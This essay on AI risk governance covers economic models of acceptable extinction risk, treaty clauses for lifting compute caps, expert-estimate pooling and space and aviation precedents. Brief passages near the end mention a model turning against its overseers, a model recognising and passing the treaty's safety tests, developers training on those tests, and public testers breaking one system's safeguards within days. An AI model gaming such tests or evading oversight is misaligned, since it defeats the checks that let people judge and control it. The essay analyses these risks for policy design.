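In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers wealth as well as health. The simpler of the paper's two models assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

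Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing everything therefore costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain in consumption from AI, so using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the cost is 12 percent from the start, so they should never begin using AI.

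How soon people should stop using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

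In the second model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
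| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| The same, with more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| The same, with more weight on the future and half the death rate | 99% | 91% | 91% |

If γ is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because wellbeing is already close to its maximum. Longer lives justify much more risk. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it sharply if AI also halves the death rate, since every later generation would live longer too.

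That last result differs from the earlier example, in which counting future people favoured waiting, because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If people can wait and adopt it later, future generations get the longer lives anyway. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work can't lower the risk any further, and only then apply calculations like these. The percentages are therefore the highest risks people should accept once waiting no longer makes AI safer, and they don't justify lifting a restriction now.

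Even so, they are very different from nuclear figures. At the proposed limit of 0.002 percent a year, the risk would take about 450 years to add up to the lowest entry in the table. But *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the danger with Covid-19 and finds that society is probably spending too little on AI safety, even if people care only about themselves.

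### Bostrom on when to go ahead

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the danger of extinction from AI, now considers how long people alive today should want to wait. His 2026 paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy if the chance x of killing everyone satisfied

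(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent.

If AI added only 20 years of life, the figure would be 33 percent.

These figures also compare AI now with no AI ever, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting pays as long as the risk falls faster than people die of other causes. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should go ahead once the remaining risk has fallen to

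(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume a starting risk of 20 percent. The last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Best wait | Risk at launch |
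|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 months | 19% |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.0% |
| 99 percent | 9.5 months | 0.5% |

In this model, the right level of risk for lifting a restriction depends on how fast safety research is reducing the remaining risk. The level is lower when research is going well, because waiting a little longer then removes a lot of risk. A limit of 0.002 percent would be right only if research were halving the remaining risk every five hours.

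Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. A cap on training computation would hold development at an earlier stage, where he thinks waiting achieves less. His advice assumes that developers can study such a system without losing control of it or letting it leak.

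Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as largely a case for speeding up AI development, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader predicted that people would quote its calculation to support acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it could form part of a more plausible view.

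Life expectancy alone is a poor test. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people killed. Under the simple calculation, a project certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would then be acceptable, because if the remaining 4 percent lived another 1,400 years, the average across everyone would be 56 years, more than the present 40. His later models allow for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and he also discusses giving priority to the worst off, but neither change brings the acceptable risk close to a nuclear limit.

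### Why extinction may need a stricter rule

Governments can justify imposing ordinary risks partly because the people who gain can compensate those who lose and regulators can correct mistakes, but neither would be possible after human extinction. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but he recognises that many people would disagree and that their view could justify stricter limits.

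An AI company would also be risking the lives of 8 billion people, most of whom had not agreed to it, whereas a heart patient agrees to surgery and is the one who dies if it fails. Those 8 billion people have different interests. As Bostrom acknowledges, the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, who can wait longer for it to become safer.

People who die waiting for a cure haven't agreed to the restriction either. One objection is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so a developer should meet a higher standard than a cautious government. This objection is weaker when the government forbids work that would have produced the cure, because the government is then doing more than failing to help.

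The strongest argument for restraint is that a catastrophe would permanently end the benefits of AI, which a delay would only postpone. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that some realistic scenarios leave people too little time to make the next generation of AI safe, and that ruling out restraint in those scenarios amounts to planning for everyone to die. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold AI back considerably despite the drawbacks. He particularly wants governments to be able to slow AI development if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

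This argument depends on the delay eventually ending. If an agreement sets a limit that no developer can show it has met, the benefits are lost instead of postponed, and the relevant comparison is with never having AI.

### The risk from the restriction itself

A restriction can also fail to prevent the danger. Suppose the members of an agreement would face a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if they built a powerful AI system now, or 0.2 percent if they waited. A country outside the agreement might build one first during the delay, with less care and a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. (All the figures are invented.) If there is a 20 percent chance that the outsider gets there first, the total risk from waiting is

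0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.76 percent,

so waiting is still safer. If the chance is 40 percent, the total is 1.32 percent and the restriction has made everyone less safe. The two choices are equal at about 29 percent.

Members could lower the outsider's chances by controlling the supply of AI chips. Carlsmith sees this as a real source of leverage but expects it to weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the chips that escape control. A strict risk limit that kept restrictions in place for decades could therefore increase the danger from outside. But any government could use the same reasoning to excuse moving too fast, so a claim that a rival is about to go ahead needs evidence too.

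Bostrom warns that a pause could push research into secret or military programmes, and that better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Strict worldwide enforcement would leave fewer places to cheat, but it would also make a ban harder to end once it was no longer needed. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground.

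Advanced AI might reduce other dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these against the danger from AI and finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a company's executives or an ageing head of government.

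### A fixed number or an open balance

A fixed risk limit implies a judgement about benefits even if the negotiators never discuss them. In the earlier example, AI would save 6.2 million lives a year. A yearly extinction risk of 0.078 percent would mean the same number of expected deaths, so a limit of 0.002 percent is 39 times stricter than one based only on counting lives. Negotiators could have good reasons for that, such as concern for future generations or doubts about the promised cures. But the limit doesn't show which reason they had, or whether they had one. It would also stay the same if AI turned out to save far fewer lives, or if a rival outside the agreement were a year from building the same system.

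The alternative is to lift a restriction when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Each party would have to state its assumptions but could choose ones that suited it. Using Jones's figures for a γ of 2, a company could defend a 29 percent chance of extinction by promising 10 percent growth and half the death rate. Even honest calculations can contain errors. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses, but according to a 2025 correction, the computer code had missed the best solution in some cases. After the code was corrected, pausing was worthwhile in cases where it had not been in the original results.

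A numerical limit is more useful in a dispute between governments, because they can't reopen the question of what a life is worth every time a company wants to train a model. But they need to weigh the risks against the cost of restrictions before they choose the number. They could publish their assumptions about the benefits, the length of delay and outside competition. If one of those assumptions later proved badly wrong, they would have a specific reason to revise the number. They could also set a maximum risk that no promised benefit could override, as Britain does.

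## Writing a risk number into a treaty

Negotiators who agree on a risk limit still have to write the clause that applies it. The same three expert estimates can put the risk above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000, depending on how the clause combines them. International bodies have used such limits in space exploration and air traffic control, and both cases show what can go wrong.

### What the clause has to specify

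Before NASA launched Europa Clipper towards Jupiter's moon Europa in October 2024, it had to show that the probability of contaminating an ocean was below 1 in 10,000 per mission. The *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) quotes NASA's definition of contamination as the introduction of a single living microbe from Earth into liquid water. From this rule, engineers knew which event to count and knew that the limit applied to each mission separately.

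The drafters of an AI treaty would have to make at least five choices.

| Choice | How it changes the result |
|---|---|
| Which harm | A limit on loss of control ignores engineered pandemics. A limit on any event that kills 50 people is much stricter than the same limit on extinction |
| Over what period | A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 100 over a century |
| One system or all together | Many systems can each be below a limit that they exceed in total |
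| Whose estimate | A developer, a national safety institute and an international panel could give figures that differ a hundredfold |
| Average or upper bound | An analyst whose best guess is 1 in 100,000 may think 1 in 1,000 is plausible. The guess is below a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the upper end is above it |

### Three estimates and one limit

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the three members of a panel estimate the risk at 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100.

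| Method | Result | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) | About 1 in 46,000 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | About 1 in 300 | No |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 100 | No |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes both kinds of mean as standard ways to pool forecasts. The geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, which suits people who think in powers of ten. It also gives little weight to a single high estimate. If the most worried panel member raised their estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the pooled figure would only just reach the limit. The median would not change at all, even if that person were certain of catastrophe.

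The arithmetic mean makes more sense if the experts disagree because they rely on different arguments, only one of which is right. If the three arguments are equally likely to be right, weighting each estimate by that chance, as Ord and colleagues do, gives the arithmetic mean. Even someone who gave the most worried expert only a 1 percent chance of being right would get a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, from that expert's estimate alone. The drawback is that one expert can block a decision. On a panel of three, a single estimate above 3 in 10,000 keeps the mean above the limit, whatever the others estimate.

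The choice of panel may matter as much as the choice of method. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters'. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favours the superforecasters, arguing that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes in general are more likely to specialise in them. It concedes that specialists may know of dangers the forecasters have missed. A treaty that named one of these groups would largely determine the risk estimate.

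### Twenty systems under one limit

Now suppose the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each AI system, and twenty systems each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Every one of them is well below the limit. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.

The twenty systems together carry a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, which is twice the limit of 1 in 10,000 and grows to about 1 in 500 over ten years. If the limit covered all systems together, the parties would have to divide it among them. Equal shares would allow each system 1 in 200,000, and all twenty would exceed that. A twenty-first developer would need part of another developer's share.

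In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, agreed that the chance of contaminating a planet over the whole period of exploring it for life should be at most 1 in 1,000. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, each spacefaring nation received a fraction of this total. *Planetary Contamination II* argued that both COSPAR's recommendations and US policy should take account of what the Soviet Union was actually doing on its missions to Mars and Venus. A country that spends heavily to stay within its share achieves little if another has already used up the total.

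### How the planetary limit lost its central role

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" but doesn't specify an acceptable probability. COSPAR supplied that number, so scientists could revise it without reopening the treaty. AI negotiators could copy that arrangement.

COSPAR's difficulty was in applying the number. Analysts disagreed even about the period it covered, which some defined as a number of missions and others as the 20 years from 1968. To calculate the probability of contamination, they multiplied six factors:

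P(contamination) = N × R × P(survival) × P(impact) × P(release) × P(growth)

N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft and R is the fraction left after cleaning. The remaining factors are the chances that a microbe survives the flight, reaches the surface, escapes from the spacecraft and grows.

Engineers had data or models for most of these, but almost no basis for estimating growth. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of it varied by up to ten orders of magnitude. Since the limit was fixed, the estimate of growth determined how thoroughly a country had to sterilise its spacecraft. New values in 1978 removed any need to decontaminate exploratory craft bound for the outer planets.

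The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, published in 1992, gives an example that uses the 1978 ceiling of 1 in 10 billion on the chance of growth near the surface of Mars and assumes that 1 microbe in 10,000 would reach the soil alive. A lander could then carry 100 billion microbes and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. The committee concluded that assigning a meaningful probability was futile. COSPAR had already moved away from the calculation in 1984, when it began to set requirements by destination and type of mission.

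In 2012 another committee of the National Academies advised against multiplying probabilities for icy moons too, because the factors were uncertain and often depended on each other. But the limit of 1 in 10,000 stayed in place, and NASA had to meet it for Europa Clipper in 2024. COSPAR had first adopted that figure in 1964, and the 2012 committee found no record of why.

An AI treaty would have the same weakness wherever analysts had to multiply by a factor nobody can measure, such as the chance that a capable model would turn against its overseers. Whoever set the value of that factor would in effect decide how much safety work the developer had to do.

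### A limit that helped to relax a restriction

Aviation offers a closer parallel. Aircraft flying above 29,000 feet used to have to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. Halving that gap creates six more flight levels and saves fuel. According to the FAA's *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*, an international panel first studied how aircraft performed under the old rule and concluded in 1988 that a 1,000-foot separation was technically feasible.

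African and Indian Ocean states planned to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft in September 2008. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, set a limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from collisions between aircraft at the wrong height. ICAO's *AFI RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* (2008) says meeting this limit would not be enough to show the change was safe. The 52 participating states also had to deal with 28 hazards in normal operation and 20 during the switch, and each state had to write a safety plan and certify that it was ready.

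The first risk estimate was above the limit. States agreed to reduce the number of height errors. Before a further estimate was ready, the safety case concluded that the change would be "tolerably safe". The change went ahead. According to a later ICAO paper, the data for 2024 differed little from the previous report, and the hope was still to bring the region "closer to" the limit.

The decision was less reckless than it sounds. ICAO's calculation deliberately left out the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment, which had helped keep many recorded errors from becoming collisions. Monitors can also count height errors every year, and states could go back to the wider spacing. But the case shows that governments may relax a restriction before meeting the limit if they want the benefits and have made progress on everything else.

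### Finke's comparison of lift conditions

The arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed in July 2026 rely on dates and notice periods rather than criteria for deciding that a treaty has achieved its purpose. Parties can tell whether a date has passed without estimating anything. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons ran for 15 years and could be extended by five years at a time. Any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could end it by giving two years' notice, as Japan did.

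Finke judges lift conditions by accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent. A condition preserves sovereignty if a state can still act on its own view of the danger, and it has precedent if similar conditions have worked before. Finke suggests ranking accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

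| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agreement has no planned end) | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
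| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but warns that an incident-free period under restrictions may be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

A risk number falls under progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. Finke imagines a council of experts that would estimate how likely human extinction would be over, say, 25 years of unrestricted development, and compare that with the likelihood if the agreement stayed in force. (As printed, the agreement would end if ending it made extinction substantially *more* likely, which is presumably the reverse of what Finke means.) Unlike with a fixed limit, the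 agreement could end while the risk was still high, if the restrictions were no longer reducing it.

Finke gives two reasons why a state might reject the council's answer. A government worried about mass unemployment may weigh the dangers differently from a council that worries mainly about rogue AI. The signatories as a group may also be more or less cautious than the council. In either case, a state would be bound by a judgement it did not share, and might never sign if it foresaw this.

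The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether a capable model withstands attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke cites a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break one system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

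Finke ultimately recommends that the treaty leave the conditions for lifting the restrictions to be settled later. The restrictions would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

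This plan avoids fixing a number before anyone knows how to estimate the risk, but it also postpones the argument over the number until each government knows how its own companies would fare. Because the agreement appears to end unless the parties agree on something, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait. Finke mentions a variation in which only some signatories would have to agree, which would weaken that tactic.

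### The exit conditions in existing drafts

The full text of MIRI's draft is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. But they propose no probability at which the restrictions should end. Their possible conditions are:

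- a strong research field with a years-long record of solving problems in making AI behave as intended
- an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a cautious, globally monitored AI development project

They add that world leaders may also want progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

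The draft's articles on revision and duration don't make lifting the restrictions depend on this list. The agreement has no end date, and a conference reviews it every three years. A technical body can adjust the computation thresholds, but MIRI explains that any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto a change. The cap would therefore rise when both countries wanted it to, whether or not anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits.

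*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up a council of 15 states. If the council cannot reach consensus on a new threshold within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting. A meeting needs only ten members, so six votes could raise the cap over the objections of both leading AI powers. Under the later rule, either of those powers could keep the cap in place indefinitely.

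An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), says an international agency may lift the cap once the agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy superintelligence safely. Miotti doesn't define compelling evidence. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence in a separate paragraph with no exit condition, so lifting the cap would apparently leave the ban in force.

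### How estimates could be bent

When a treaty depends on experts' estimates, experts can use their estimates to vote for the outcome they want. Suppose the treaty uses the geometric mean of three panel members' estimates, and two members honestly put the risk at 1 in 1,000. A third member who wants the cap raised can bring the result down to 1 in 10,000 by answering 1 in a million.

The arithmetic mean gives more power than the median to a member who wants the cap to stay. If two members say 1 in 100,000 and the third honestly believes 1 in 5,000, the mean is below the limit. The third can push it above the limit by answering 1 in 3,000. Nobody could show that either answer was dishonest, because no track record exists for probabilities this small. One member has less influence on the median of a large panel, so governments would fight over who appointed the majority.

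Developers who wanted the cap raised could also withhold an embarrassing test result, or train a model on the tests that the panel relies on. Their analysts could divide a disaster into more steps. Adding three steps, each with a 20 percent chance, lowers the scenario's estimated probability by a factor of 125, and each step may look reasonable by itself.

A government whose companies were behind could delay the decision by asking for another study or raising a new scenario shortly beforehand. It could also withhold intelligence the panel needed about likely attackers. Finke warns that if the condition for lifting restrictions were a period without incidents, somebody could cause incidents on purpose. If it were a global project that a particular state had to join, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

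Negotiators could make the result harder to skew by fixing the panel, the method of combining estimates and the main inputs before any developer applies, much as Dutch law prescribes the computer program for calculating risk at chemical sites. They could also have panel members submit written reasons before seeing each other's figures. But a fixed method can leave out a danger nobody knew about when the parties signed, and a procedure for updating the method gives both sides another chance to skew the result.

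### Four ways to use the number

The parties could give a risk number more or less power over the decision.

| Design | When the cap rises | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number alone | As soon as the estimate falls below the limit | A developer knows what it has to show, and no rival can refuse | Nothing protects people if the estimate is wrong |
| The number with deterministic requirements | When the estimate is below the limit and the developer meets every fixed rule | Some protection doesn't depend on the estimate | The parties need rules that work, and AI has few tested ones |
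| The number as a veto | Only if the parties choose to raise it, which they may not do while the estimate is above the limit | A low estimate never forces anyone to take a dangerous step | One party may be able to keep the cap forever |
| Measurable stand-ins | When the measurements pass | Inspectors can repeat the measurements | A system can pass and still be dangerous |

Suppose a panel uses the geometric mean and puts a new model's risk at 1 in 46,000, below the limit of 1 in 10,000. Inspectors then discover that any employee could copy the model onto a portable drive.

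If the treaty relied on the number alone, the cap would rise anyway, unless the panel revised its estimate in time. This design is attractive because it leaves no room for discretion, which is what each government most fears a rival having. It also gives everyone the strongest reason to distort the estimate, because nothing else affects the outcome.

With deterministic requirements, the cap would stay in place until the developer had secured the model. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 combines numbers and fixed rules in this way, as did the African airspace plan. For AI, the rules might require secure storage and a shutdown system that the model cannot reach. African states went ahead with the airspace plan despite a risk estimate above the limit, partly because they had made progress on the other requirements. An AI treaty should therefore also state that meeting the fixed rules doesn't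 excuse exceeding the risk limit.

If the number were only a veto, the parties could still refuse to raise the cap because of the portable drive, even if the estimate was low enough. This design suits the evidence better than the first, because it is easier to show that a risk is too high than that it is low enough. One credible route to catastrophe is enough to put an estimate above the limit, but a low total is convincing only if analysts have considered every route. A developer would also gain less from a flattering estimate, since the developer would still have to persuade the parties.

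The drawback is that restrictions might never end. A government could vote against lifting them because its companies were behind, and a developer could spend years on safety without any assurance of a result. States that lost patience might withdraw. Finke would let them leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The parties could reduce the risk of deadlock by requiring a new vote at fixed intervals and written reasons from any government that voted no.

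The fourth design replaces the estimate with something inspectors can count, much as nuclear regulators use core damage in place of deaths. Under the planetary protection rules that followed COSPAR's probability limit, a Mars lander could carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, or 30 if it was looking for life. Technicians heated samples to 80°C, incubated them for 72 hours and counted the colonies, a test that any space agency could repeat. However, the National Academies note that such methods can miss up to 99 percent of the microbes in a population, and that a spore count gives little information about whether the survivors could grow on Mars.

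The 2012 committee's alternative for icy moons was a list of seven yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether the destination lacks liquid water. A yes to any of them would release the mission from further measures. Otherwise, engineers would have to heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours. One yes is enough because microbes from Earth cannot grow without water, whatever else is true. (A probability of 1 in 10,000 reappears in one of the questions, about the chance of reaching a habitable place within 1,000 years.)

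For AI, complete isolation from other computers might come close to such a barrier, but developers want the cap raised so that they can connect more capable models to the world. Other stand-ins, such as success in shutdown drills or resistance to a fixed number of hours of attack, would give weaker protection. In the example, inspectors would catch the portable drive only if the list included storage. Developers would also work to pass whatever tests the treaty named, and a model might recognise those tests. The parties would need a way to replace tests that no longer tracked the danger, and a rule for models that pass every test but whose risk the experts still put above the limit.
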